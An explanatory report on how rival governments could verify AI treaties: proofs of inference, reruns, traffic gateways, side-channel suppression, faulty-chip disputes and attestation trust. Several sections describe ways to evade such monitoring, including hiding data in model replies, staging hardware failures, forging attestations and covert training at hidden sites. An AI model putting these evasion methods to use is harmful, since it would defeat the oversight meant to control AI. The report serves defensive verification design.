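These proofs work by turning a computation into equations and testing them at random points. Much of an AI model's work is multiplying matrices, which means adding up many products. Suppose State A claims that the sum of a polynomial *g*(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*), over all 2ⁿ ways of setting each variable to 0 or 1, equals *v*. One common method, the sumcheck protocol, goes as follows:

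1. State A adds up the terms but leaves *x*₁ as a variable, and sends State B the resulting polynomial, *g*₁(*x*₁).
2. State B checks that *g*₁(0) + *g*₁(1) = *v*, and then picks a random number *r*₁.
3. State A now has to prove that the remaining sum, with *x*₁ fixed at *r*₁, equals *g*₁(*r*₁).
4. They repeat this for each of the other variables, after which State B only has to check one value of *g*.

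A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. If *v* is false, State A has to send a false polynomial in the first round. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so the false polynomial will almost certainly differ from the true one at a random *r*₁, and State A then has to send another false polynomial in the next round. With random numbers drawn from about 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, State A's chance of getting through every round is negligible. In a full system, State A also commits to the weights in advance and masks its messages with random numbers, so State B learns only that the claim is true.

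State A pays for this with computing time. Proof systems often use 256-bit numbers, while AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit ones, and the proof has to account for every intermediate value. When State A fine-tunes a model with 7 billion parameters, proving one step takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, which fits on one GPU only because the program handles the layers one at a time. Xia and colleagues collected these costs for systems published since 2024:

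| System | What it proves | Size of model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds on one A100 |
| DeepProve (2026) | A whole generated reply | 124 million and 270 million | 174 and 86 tokens a minute on a server without GPUs |
| Attestable (2026) | A model's replies | 31 billion | 53 tokens a second on one H100 |
| VeriLoRA (2026) | One step of fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds on one A100 |
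| zkLLMPoT (2026) | That a trained model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor picks | 1.1 to 13 billion | 41 to 131 seconds for most of a 512-token check |

The systems use different hardware, security levels and input lengths, so the figures give only a rough idea of progress. Even the oldest result, zkLLM's, shows that proofs could be practical for a small sample. Like an ordinary rerun, a proof needs only one pass over a request and its reply. Proving 300 such passes, each of 2,048 tokens, would take one A100 about 2.8 days. Cankaya notes that zkLLM's proving time grew roughly with the square root of the model's size. If this continued up to a trillion parameters, 300 proofs would take about 24 days on one GPU, or two and a half days on ten. But a model that size would be far larger than any in the table, and the GPUs would probably run out of memory first.

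Attestable's system is much faster. At 53 tokens a second, it would need a little over three hours for 300 replies of 2,048 tokens from a model more than twice as large as zkLLM's. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that, by 12 August, the company had neither named its proof system nor published anything that would let outsiders repeat its tests. A government could not rely on such proofs until its cryptographers had examined how they work, because a flaw might let State A prove something false.

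### What a valid proof leaves out

A proof may cover a slightly different computation from the one that ran on the rack. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so their developers usually convert the model first. State B would then have to tolerate small differences between the proof and the recorded replies, and State A could hide information in those differences. Cankaya describes reproducing a chip's exact rounding inside a proof as an open problem. Using whole numbers on the rack itself might avoid this problem. Attestable's system works directly with 8-bit integers, so a proof could in principle match a rack's computation in that format.

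Most systems also reveal the model's architecture, such as the number and size of its layers, which a developer may want to keep secret. Cankaya cites a method that hides the architecture too, but it works only for convolutional networks, which are used mostly for images.

Xia and colleagues warn that a provider can choose a large model's weights so that it does no more than a much smaller model would, and the proof will still be valid. If State A got such a model approved, it could declare that the model had kept the rack busy for the whole hour, do the same work with the smaller model, and use the spare capacity for something else. To rule this out, State B would have to examine the weights, perhaps in a rerun facility.

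Some proof systems depend on elliptic curves. If the unnamed weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 affected those curves, an attacker might be able to forge proofs. Other systems rely on hash functions instead, and Xia and colleagues consider these systems plausibly safe against quantum computers as well. A treaty would be safer with hash-based systems, even if their proofs were larger.

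### Proving a training run

Proving a whole training run would be far more expensive. VeriLoRA covers a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small addition to the model, and proving one step still takes about a thousand times as long as running it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate, reported by Baker and colleagues, that proofs would make full training about 500,000 times as expensive.

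In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way to avoid most of this overhead. State A would hash intermediate results as it trained the model, while network taps hashed the messages between its servers. When State B picked a step to check, State A would repeat it on its own GPUs and feed the intermediate numbers into a program that produced the proof. The program would follow the rounding rules of the GPU's own number formats, so the proof would cover the calculation the GPU actually performed.

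For each matrix multiplication, the program would recompute only a random sample of the results. If 1 per cent of the results were wrong, a check of 4,605 would miss every error with a probability of 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. An error in a single number would probably go unnoticed, but State A could gain little from it. Like an ordinary rerun, the method would cover only the steps that State B picked.

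Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their method would add roughly 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Most of that would go towards making the GPUs' work exactly repeatable. They expect the proofs to cost a fraction of one per cent of the training budget.

They also list 13 unsolved research problems. They consider the riskiest to be proving that backpropagation, the stage of training that works out how to adjust each weight, was done correctly, and say nobody has done this for a model with even a million parameters. They are presumably referring to proofs of the arithmetic GPUs actually use, since VeriLoRA already proves backpropagation for fine-tuning with whole numbers. If such proofs turned out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the method.

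They estimate that a first version could be ready in about 36 months, or around the middle of 2029. It would not cover reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model after its main training, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Both are increasingly important to the most capable AI systems, so a treaty covering those systems would still need reruns for much of their training.

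## What must still be trusted when every party reruns?

A rerun needs no chip maker's signature, but State B still has to trust the machine that compares the results. State B also has to know that State A recorded all its work, which depends largely on who watches the building. When a result doesn't match, both governments need a way to tell whether a chip was broken or someone lied.

### How independent is a government's own equipment?

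By Cankaya's strict standard, a government should distrust any chip that it did not make and assemble at home, even after inspecting it. It should also distrust any software unless its own people wrote it or engineers can prove it mathematically correct.

Probably no government has an accelerator that meets this standard. TSMC has begun making some of Nvidia's chips in Arizona, but it makes most of them in Taiwan, and much of their memory comes from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung. In 2025 the research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910C and reported finding parts from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei has since announced memory of its own. Chip designers in both the US and China have long used software from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence. Two rivals could therefore rerun a computation separately on chips that share a foundry, memory suppliers and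 design tools.

A dishonest supplier can do less damage here than someone with a copied attestation key, who can sign any report. To fake a rerun, the supplier would have to make State B's accelerator reproduce a claimed result that the accelerator never receives. The small machine that holds the claimed result is more exposed. A hidden change to it could make every comparison succeed, so Cankaya's standard matters most there.

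The hardware that must still be trusted can be simple. Cankaya cites TrustGuard, a research design in which a small chip redoes a processor's arithmetic before any output leaves. Its prototype took 3,543 lines of hardware code, short enough for engineers to attempt a mathematical proof that it is correct. It ran on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. Cankaya and colleagues favour FPGAs because a saboteur in the factory can't know in advance what most of the chip will do. The largest FPGA makers are American, but China has its own, and a circuit this small doesn't need the newest factories.

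### Who has enough hardware?

Checking a sample of requests takes little equipment. An accelerator running at a tenth of an H100's rated speed would need under 11 hours for the audit of 3,200 requests described earlier. Memory is the tighter limit, since a terabyte of weights needs at least six accelerators with 192 gigabytes each. One server with eight GPUs could therefore audit a site every day. Checking the training run in the earlier example would occupy about 100 accelerators for weeks.

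The United States and China both have far more than that, but they may not have the right chips. An exact rerun has to reproduce the rounding of the chip that ran the original computation, and Cankaya's program for imitating that rounding covers only older Nvidia chips. China can't buy Blackwell GPUs under licence. American inspectors who wanted Ascend chips would face their own Commerce Department's warning that using them could break export rules.

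The governments could make exceptions, or State A could lend State B the chips. State B can use borrowed chips even if it distrusts them, but it should receive them before State A does the work, because a chip delivered afterwards might contain a table of false answers to the requests State B was going to check.

Rerunning on another maker's chips gives a rougher check. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that Meta trained tens of models on both Nvidia and AMD GPUs, using thousands of GPUs per run. The training loss, the error score that training tries to reduce, differed by no more than 0.3 per cent between the two. A match that close would make a declared run plausible, but a small amount of banned data might change the loss by less than that.

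Most other states make no accelerators, but many could buy or rent a few dozen, and one of them might run the third cluster in Cankaya's rerun facility. If that cluster were built from American parts, China might regard it as a second American one. Washington still couldn't use it to forge a pass, because China's own cluster could reject the result. The third cluster's independence matters when the other two disagree, since its result suggests which of them is wrong. States with chip factories, such as Japan, South Korea and Germany, might at least build the machine that compares the results at home.

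### A gateway for everything that leaves

Reruns cover only the work that State A recorded. To expose unrecorded work, Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. State A would then have to account for all the traffic. A packet leaving the site would go through four steps:

1. The gateway overwrites the parts of the packet's header that a sender can choose freely, such as the port number. Choosing port 5000 or 5001 sends one bit, and at 1,000 connections a second this adds up to about 10 megabytes a day.
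2. It fills those parts with jointly generated random numbers, which neither government can choose.
3. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them carry no message.
4. State B's processor hashes the packet's contents and sends the hash to State B over a separate fibre.

State B's processor handles unencrypted traffic, so State A must make sure that only hashes leave it. A splitter on the fibre gives State A a copy of the hashes, which it checks by recomputing them from its own stored traffic. State A's equipment also resends the hashes at regular times, and State B checks the resent copy, as with verdicts from the rerun facility. Neither government has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

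Even correct hashes can leak secrets, because the design omits the secret random number that an ordinary commitment includes. Chatbots often send a reply one token at a time, and a model's vocabulary has only about 200,000 tokens. If State B knew the rest of the message, it could hash the message with each possible token and see which hash matched. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a single chip as fast as those built for Bitcoin mining could recover any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Sending ten tokens at a time, or hashing a hundred packets together, would prevent this.

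The main running cost they estimate is storage, because State A has to keep everything the gateway hashes. They assume 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, with about 200 bytes sent per token, which comes to 40 gigabytes a second, or 1,260 petabytes a year. At early 2026 prices, the hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. State B's hashes would fill another 200 petabytes, which would need about €3.6 million of drives.

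The estimate leaves out backup copies and the servers that hold the drives. But it assumes the most wasteful way of sending replies, and Cankaya and colleagues think better data handling could cut storage by several orders of magnitude. It also assumes the site mainly sells text, though Cankaya lists the real mix of traffic at AI data centres as an open question.

Nobody has built the complete gateway. Cankaya and colleagues simulated part of it in software at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Other researchers have built devices that clean packet headers at the higher speed, but only for users who trust the device.

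### What the gateway misses

The gateway records what leaves a site, but the chips inside may compute much more than that. State A could train a banned model and leave it on the site's disks until the agreement ended.

It could also hide the results in ordinary replies, because approximate reruns tolerate small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a fully busy site with 200,000 GPUs could send out 40 megabits a second, enough to transmit a one-terabyte model in under three days.

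Staged hardware failures would carry much less hidden data. State A could cut a reply short, blame the hardware, and encode about 13 bits in where the reply stopped. A site of that size should have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day, so State A could hide roughly one kilobit a day among them.

Hidden data centres are a bigger problem, especially if they cooperate with declared ones. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes how this might work for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and developers adjust its weights to favour the successful attempts. Making the attempts takes most of the computing and looks like ordinary use of a model. A state could make them at its declared sites, smuggle out the best 1 per cent, and adjust the weights at a hidden site.

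The essay supposes that the hidden site has 5 per cent of the state's accelerators. If the state has a million, that would be 50,000, five times as many as in the training run above. Intelligence agencies might not notice, since their median error in past estimates of covert assets such as tanks and warheads was up to 15 per cent, according to the essay.

The essay proposes three measures, any one of which would probably make covert training impractical with current methods. Verifiers could show that declared work uses more than 95 per cent of the chips' capacity, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or get the traffic that reruns can't explain below 0.01 per cent of the total. The essay originally called it an open question whether verifiers could do any of this at short notice, but a later edit predicts prototypes of some measures within months.

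*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends finding hidden sites by tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. Few factories make the chips, but many small sites can train a model together. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to check that none left. Interviews and whistleblower protections could also help.

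Tracking chips means relying on their makers again. China would need shipment records from Nvidia and TSMC to estimate how many accelerators the United States had, and the United States would need them from Huawei and SMIC. A maker willing to forge attestations might also leave a few thousand chips out of its records, unless inspectors in the factory counted them as well.

### Guards, seals and inspections

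The gateway is useful only if data has no other way out. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveys the other possible routes. In one experiment, researchers used ordinary computer memory as a radio transmitter and sent 100,000 bits per second through a 15-centimetre concrete wall. Others sent 17 million bits per second as sound through a 6-centimetre steel plate. Power cables and cooling water can also carry signals.

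The capacity of any such route has a limit:

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

Here *C* is the number of bits per second, *B* is the width of the frequency band, and *S*/*N* is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. Metal enclosures and filters weaken the signal, and jammers add noise. To limit a band one gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits per second, State B would have to make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. State B can subtract its own jamming from what its sensors pick up, because it knows what noise it sent out. MIRI expects the equipment to cost less than 1 per cent as much as the cluster. That estimate comes from three weeks of research, and nobody has tested the whole arrangement.

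MIRI would tolerate a leak of a few kilobits per second. Leaking a model with 70 billion parameters at five kilobits per second would take more than three years, but a hidden model could send out about nine million words of English a day at that rate. State B would therefore still need evidence that declared work kept the chips busy.

People have to protect all this equipment. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of the following:

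- who enters the data centre and which devices they touch
- the cables of the network taps
- the outer perimeter
- radio signals and sound, through sensors that can send State B nothing except an alarm

Inspectors would also examine random samples of the splitters, the sensors and any seals. MIRI suggests setting some devices in clear resin full of reflective particles and recording the particles' positions, so that a replacement would look different. Cankaya wouldn't rely on seals alone, because nobody knows all the ways a capable state could tamper with them. Inspectors could take servers apart or send them to a laboratory, though MIRI is unsure whether even this would favour the inspector over someone who had hidden a device well.

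State A could secretly rehearse an attack on a copy of the equipment. But during the real attack, it couldn't switch off State B's devices, because State B would notice the missing hashes. It would have to make those devices send hashes that would pass a later rerun, without alerting the guards. This is much harder than signing a report with a copied key.

A bribed or threatened guard could make cheating easier. Cankaya suggests that teams of inspectors with diverse backgrounds should watch one another. MIRI also counts on unannounced inspections. Both governments may find these hard to accept, because Chinese inspectors would need to be allowed into American companies' data centres, and American inspectors into Chinese ones.

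### Broken chips and false accusations

A slightly defective chip can return a wrong number without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption (SDC). If this happens during State A's original run, the wrong result goes into the records and an honest rerun won't match it. State B can rule out faults in its own equipment by repeating the rerun on a second machine, but it can't repeat the original run.

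Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, monitored training at the Chinese company ByteDance for 35 million GPU-hours, equal to 10,000 GPUs running for about five months. They found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. Only three caused a visible failure. The monitor checked some calculations only occasionally, so the true number of incidents may be higher.

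Other companies have reported similar rates. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Meta that work out to about one incident every eight days on 16,000 GPUs, and Google's rate of one every week or two. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports that Meta found silent corruption on about one machine in a thousand.

An honest government could fail an inspection because of a bad chip. At ByteDance's rate, a training run on 10,000 accelerators for 90 days would have about 11 incidents. If each spoiled one of the run's 100,000 steps, checking 300 random steps would have a 3 per cent chance of finding a spoiled one, and checking 3,000 would have a 28 per cent chance.

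State A might struggle to prove its innocence, because a faulty GPU may not fail every time. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on a GPU they knew to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. Another GPU passed every test after a restart and failed again a month later. The manufacturer's tests caught only two of eight faulty machines, though the machines had already passed screening before entering service. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 faulty GPUs and replayed the work that had exposed them. Some gave a wrong result every time, and others as rarely as once in 100 million runs. About 40 per cent of the faults appeared around a year after the GPU entered service, so false alarms may become more common as a data centre ages.

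The same uncertainty would help a state that wanted to cheat. State A could train a model on banned data at a hidden site, add the result to the declared model in a single step, and blame the mismatch on a faulty chip. It could also keep defective GPUs and present one as the cause whenever its records failed a check.

A false claim of hardware failure must still fit the evidence. Lei and colleagues traced one fault to a single unit of a GPU, whose errors came in groups of four at regular intervals. Another was a single flipped bit in memory. Because a rerun works from the recorded reply, one wrong calculation should disturb only a few tokens, unless the wrong number stays in the model's working memory. A banned model's reply would differ from the rerun in many places.

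Training is harder to judge because a single wrong value can spread across the whole cluster. But an investigator could still compare the size and pattern of the change with the errors the suspected GPU produces when it fails.

Better engineering would leave State A less room to blame faulty GPUs. ByteDance's monitor slowed training by only 0.86 per cent, and Lei and colleagues know of only one faulty GPU that it missed. A treaty could require State A to run a similar monitor and report faults before State B chose its sample. State A would also have to keep any GPU it blamed, so that both sides could replay the original work on it. General stress tests would not be enough, since Zheng and colleagues found that they miss more than 60 per cent of defective GPUs.

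Such replays are practical at scale. Zheng and colleagues made ByteDance's large training runs exactly repeatable while changing their speed by less than 0.01 per cent, and could replay part of a run on fewer GPUs. They worked on their own company's chips and software. They also found that a different network layout changed the results, so State A would have to record the layout.

The two governments could also agree on how many mismatches to tolerate. Suppose hardware faults spoil one job in 10,000 and State B reruns 3,000 jobs a month. If three mismatches in a month triggered an investigation, an honest State A would face an investigation about once every 23 years. If State A falsified one job in 3,000, it would have a 14 per cent chance of triggering an investigation in any month and an 84 per cent chance over a year. Several mismatches from the same bad GPU would have to count as one,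 or a single fault could trigger an investigation.

Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating over ambiguous technical evidence, and wants every investigation to end in a finding of either error or malice. That may not always be possible. If a GPU fails once in 100 million runs, even a long series of replays might neither confirm the fault nor rule it out. The treaty would need a rule for unresolved cases, such as counting them towards the monthly limit without treating any single case as proof of cheating.

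## Can attestation satisfy a government that suspects the maker's home state?

China should be most worried when it is State B, the rack is in the United States, and the accelerators come from Nvidia. In this example, all 72 reports for the hour on 3 March are valid. How much they should reassure China depends on whether a cheating American government could have produced the same reports.

### What a valid report does to suspicion

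Let *s* be the chance, in China's judgement, that State A is cheating, and *f* the chance that a cheating State A could forge valid reports. If an honest State A always delivers valid reports, Bayes' rule gives China's suspicion after it has seen them:

*s*′ = *sf* / (*sf* + 1 − *s*)

Suppose China initially puts the chance that State A is cheating at 10 per cent. Out of 1,000 governments like State A, 100 would be cheating and 900 honest. If every cheat can forge the reports, China receives 1,000 sets that pass verification, 100 of them false, and its estimate stays at 10 per cent. If only one cheat in ten can forge them, China receives 910 sets that pass, 10 of them false, and its estimate falls to about 1.1 per cent.

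| Chance that a cheat could forge the reports | Suspicion afterwards, starting from 10% | Suspicion afterwards, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 50% |
| 90% | 9.1% | 47% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 33% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) lists assumptions that keep *f* low for an ordinary customer: the chip works as its maker claims, nobody (including the manufacturer) knows the root-of-trust key, and an attacker who holds the chip can't extract that key cheaply. China has reason to doubt all of these. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that even if a manufacturer and a spy agency forged reports together, they could not necessarily decrypt work already running in a genuine TEE. That may reassure a prover who fears theft, but the verifier could still receive false evidence. Accidental flaws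 also raise *f*. The survey cites the ÆPIC Leak, a processor bug that let attackers extract secrets and forge attestations using only software.

Collecting 72 reports instead of one hardly helps, because someone who can certify new keys can forge all of them and do it again every hour for a year. The 72 reports would be much stronger evidence than one if a forger had to get lucky with each.

A perfect forger also changes what a missing report means. Suppose that China puts the chance that a rack is cheating at 10 per cent, and that honest racks fail to report 2 per cent of the time. If one cheat in ten can forge reports and the others send nothing, a missing report raises that chance to 83 per cent. If every cheat can forge reports and never misses one, all the missing reports come from honest racks.

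These sums assume that the decision to cheat doesn't depend on the ability to forge. A careful government would cheat on an attested rack only if it could forge the reports. In the example, 90 of the 100 would-be cheats would then comply, and China would receive 1,000 valid sets, 10 of them false. Its suspicion would be 1 per cent, almost the same as before, but it could reach that figure before any reports arrived. The reassurance would come from the requirement to attest, and only if China already believed that forgery is hard.

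### Chips from the verifier's own state

China could ask for accelerators from a Chinese maker. Washington couldn't order Huawei to certify a false key and would have to steal one. But the chips would still stand in an American building, where their owner could try to extract the keys. If *m* is the chance that State A gets a key through the maker and *o* the chance that it extracts one from its own machines, then

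*f* = 1 − (1 − *m*)(1 − *o*).

Say that *m* is 90 per cent for Nvidia and 5 per cent for Huawei, and that *o* is 30 per cent in an unguarded building and 5 per cent in one that Chinese inspectors watch. The figures are invented, but they show how the two routes combine when China starts from a suspicion of 10 per cent:

| Chips | Suspicion without guards | Suspicion with guards |
|---|---|---|
| American | 9.4% | 9.1% |
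| Chinese | 3.6% | 1.1% |

Guards achieve almost nothing while China distrusts the maker. Once it trusts the maker, they remove most of what is left.

American companies are unlikely to run their best models on Huawei's chips, and the Commerce Department's warning about Ascend gives them a legal reason to refuse. But some Chinese data centres already use Nvidia's H200s, and there the United States could get real assurance from attestation, at least until Chinese chips replace the American ones. A treaty that relied on this would give Washington better evidence about China than Beijing got about the United States, so Beijing would have little reason to sign it.

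A milder option keeps the same chips but changes who approves their firmware. Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to transfer this authority from the vendor to a chosen verifier by revoking cryptographic keys. China could then prevent American accelerators from running any firmware it had not inspected. But the accelerators' identity keys would still come from Nvidia, and someone with a copy of those keys could sign false reports without running any firmware.

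### Pairing reports from rival makers

Reports from two makers help China only if both cover the same fact. In an ordinary server, the processor's report covers the software and the GPU's covers the GPU, so a forger needs to corrupt only one, even if the processor is Chinese. Suppose Washington had a 90 per cent chance of corrupting Nvidia's report and a 10 per cent chance of corrupting one signed with a Chinese maker's key. If each report covers a different part of the machine, Washington's chance of forging the result, *f*, is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9, or 91 per cent, and China's suspicion falls only from 10 to 9.2 per cent. If both reports cover the same fact, Washington has to corrupt both, so *f* is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 per cent, and China's suspicion falls to 1 per cent.

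*Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) states that distributing trust works when people can believe that the parties are not colluding. Its design protects users' privacy as long as either the TEE maker's guarantees hold or nobody has compromised the rest of the platform, including its operator. This division suits a user who doubts one company. But in an American data centre full of American chips, China would see one government with power over both the maker and the operator.

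An American maker and a Chinese one are a more believable pair. Aarne and Petrie use this pairing in their proposal for twin security chips, one from each bloc, but both chips would get their information about the work from the same accelerator. If China thought that Washington had an even chance of making the accelerator misreport, *f* would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.09, or about 55 per cent, and China's suspicion would fall only to 5.7 per cent.

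Harack and colleagues think states could run confidential computing and network-based commitments in parallel, each with its own root of trust. The chips would report what the rack had loaded, and devices on the cables would record what went in and out. The two reports need separate sources of information as well as separate signers, so that somebody who used Nvidia's key to forge the chips' reports would still have to produce traffic that matched them.

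Other countries would still have to worry about collusion. If China and the United States both wanted to exceed a global limit, each might sign the other's false reports.

### Auditing signed reports with reruns

If the rack's software signs a log entry for every job, State B could test whether the entries are true by rerunning a random sample of the jobs on its own equipment.

This works only if State B doesn't draw its sample from the signed log. Suppose that the rack answered 100,000 requests, 1,000 of them with a banned model, and that State A used a forged key to sign a log that left those 1,000 out. The other 99,000 entries are true, so State B could rerun every one and find nothing wrong. The network taps record all the traffic, logged or not, so State B should find the omission if it samples from their record instead. One per cent of those requests have no log entry, so 300 random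 picks would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Cankaya separates recording evidence from evaluating it, which makes this kind of sampling possible.

Gloria Z describes a similar check, in which all traffic passes through a gateway, the auditor picks packets at random, and the operator shows that each one belongs to work it had already committed to. A Merkle tree keeps that proof short. State A hashes its records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains, which it hands over in advance. To show that one record out of a billion belongs to the tree, it supplies only 30 intermediate hashes, less than a kilobyte. Gloria Z suggests doing the reruns in confidential virtual machines, but China would avoid depending on American makers again if it used its own machines.

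Once State B has such a sample, attestation from a distrusted maker adds little to its evidence about recorded work. To bring China's suspicion down from 10 to 1 per cent, *f* has to fall to about 9 per cent. If 1 per cent of the jobs are false, this takes 239 reruns without attestation. With attestation reports, it takes 229 if China thinks a cheat could forge them nine times in ten, and 170 if it thinks a cheat could forge them half the time. These figures assume that forging the reports doesn't make it any easier to escape the reruns. A set of reports that China strongly distrusts therefore adds about as much evidence as ten reruns, which a few server processors could finish in minutes.

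Attestation could be much more useful for work that never leaves the building, such as a banned model that State A trains and keeps on its own disks. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* argues for checks inside the chips because new AI abilities can appear unexpectedly, which makes it hard to decide how often inspectors should visit. A chip could report continuously. But reruns of recorded traffic can't audit a chip's reports on hidden internal work, so China would have to rely most on Nvidia's signature where it had the fewest ways to test it.

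Timing a machine's memory might give some evidence about its internal work without using the maker's key. State B would ask for a calculation on a random piece of the data that State A says is loaded, and measure how long the answer takes. If the memory held a different model, the server would have to fetch the data from another server, and the answer would arrive late. Cankaya estimates that a server reads its own memory in roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server over a fast network takes one or two microseconds. On a well-tuned connection, the timing noise would be about a tenth of the network delay. Cankaya knows of no one who has shown that such a test can tell one server's memory from another's.

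Even a long series of matching reruns would not show that the maker is honest. After 3,000 matches, State B could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one job in a thousand had been false during that period, but a government with a stolen key might be saving it for a crisis.

### Would a government fear getting caught?

Random checks deter only a government that minds being caught. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, studied cryptographic protocols in which several parties compute something together without revealing their private data. Designers usually assumed either that the parties would follow the rules while trying to learn extra information, or that they might do anything at all. Protocols built for the second assumption were often too slow to use, so Aumann and Lindell defined a covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but doesn't want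 to be caught.

Aumann and Lindell's guarantee depends on a number ε between 0 and 1, called the deterrence factor. If a party's strategy would let it cheat successfully with probability *p*, the honest parties will catch it with probability at least ε*p*. The guarantee has to depend on *p* because, as Aumann and Lindell point out, a party that cheats only 1 per cent of the time can't be caught more than 1 per cent of the time. In their protocol, one party prepares several scrambled copies of the computation and the other opens all but one to check them. With three copies, and each input bit split into three random shares, ε is one half, and with ten of each it rises to about nine tenths.

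They also require the protocol itself to detect the cheating. Attestation can't do this if the cheater has a genuine certified key, because every check State B makes will pass. The chance of detection, which they call ε, is then zero, so even a severe penalty gives State A no reason to hold back. Rerunning a sample of the computations in the taps' record would give State B a chance of detecting the cheating.

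Under Cankaya's rule, cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection, *q*, multiplied by the penalty for being caught, *C*, is greater than the expected gain, *G*, or *qC* > *G*. This assumes that the cheat keeps the gain even when caught. If being caught also means losing the gain, the condition becomes *qC* > (1 − *q*)*G*, which is much easier to meet. With a 95 per cent chance of detection, the penalty has to be slightly larger than the gain under the first condition, but only about a twentieth of it under the second. Aumann and Lindell compare the difference to a bank robber who may or may not keep the money after being caught. A government that had trained a banned model would probably keep it after being caught, since nobody could confirm that it had deleted every copy.

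Aumann and Lindell thought the covert adversary model would suit many political and diplomatic settings, where being caught brings embarrassment and bad publicity, but warned against assuming that parties will avoid detection "at any price". The history of arms control supports both points. The Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons programme for years after joining the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 60 people, officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. The treaty had no inspections, so the chance of being caught was small. North Korea, by contrast, expelled international inspectors in 2002 and announced a few weeks later that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government willing to break an agreement openly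 is not a covert adversary, so no sampling rate will deter it.

The Sverdlovsk excuse also shows why proof matters. Cankaya warns that deterrence weakens if a cheat can plausibly blame a malfunction. If other governments accepted such an excuse half the time, a 95 per cent chance of detection would deter no better than a 47.5 per cent chance, and the penalty would have to be more than twice the gain from cheating.

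For AI, the gain might be very large. Aarne and Petrie model two powers that have agreed to limit AI development. Each gets a payoff of 1 while both comply. If one secretly breaks the agreement and the other finds out, both race. Winning the race is worth *U*, an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both with probability *P*, and the first to cheat wins with probability *W* if there is no catastrophe. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

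*U*(1 − *P*)*W* < 1.

With the example values *U* = 1.5 and *P* = 0.1, cheating is worthwhile only if the cheat has more than a 74 per cent chance of winning. If the other side discovers the cheating almost at once, the chance is close to 50 per cent, and the agreement holds. Slow detection gives the cheat a longer lead. The speed of detection therefore matters as much as its probability, and a forged attestation that went unnoticed for a year would be especially dangerous.

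The result depends heavily on *U*. If *U* is 2, the threshold falls to 56 per cent. If *U* is above about 2.2, cheating is worthwhile even when the other side notices immediately. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise between a state that cares almost only about keeping what it has, whose *U* would be near 1, and one that values extra territory and resources in proportion to their size, whose *U* would be between 2 and 10. They also count losing the race as no better than a global catastrophe, and admit that this probably makes cheating look less tempting than it would be. So the covert-adversary model describes a cautious government well, but the drafters of a treaty can't assume that its members will always be cautious.

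### What should engineers build?

Gloria Z, who wrote as a fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance programme, is the most hopeful about attestation. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil have designed AI services whose customers can check that the company can't read their data. A treaty auditor would follow much the same steps, so governments could build on systems that companies already have commercial reasons to improve. Gloria Z also wants open hardware, and notes that some commercial products, such as Chromebooks, already contain open security designs. Security tools shared by parties that distrust each other, such as encryption algorithms and the Linux kernel, have tended to become public, and Gloria Z expects the same of hardware.

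Commercial demand will probably fix some problems sooner than others. WhatsApp users worry that the company might read their private messages, but few would pay extra for protection against a forged Nvidia certificate. Gloria Z accepts that companies gain little from resisting extreme adversaries but still considers the vendors' control of the keys the biggest open question. Aarne and Petrie are more sceptical of commercial designs because makers hurry to release new chips and buyers are poorly equipped to judge their security. They would prefer a slower, open, government-funded process. Baker and colleagues collected evidence that supports this scepticism. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies, and Nvidia had no programme that paid outsiders for reporting flaws.

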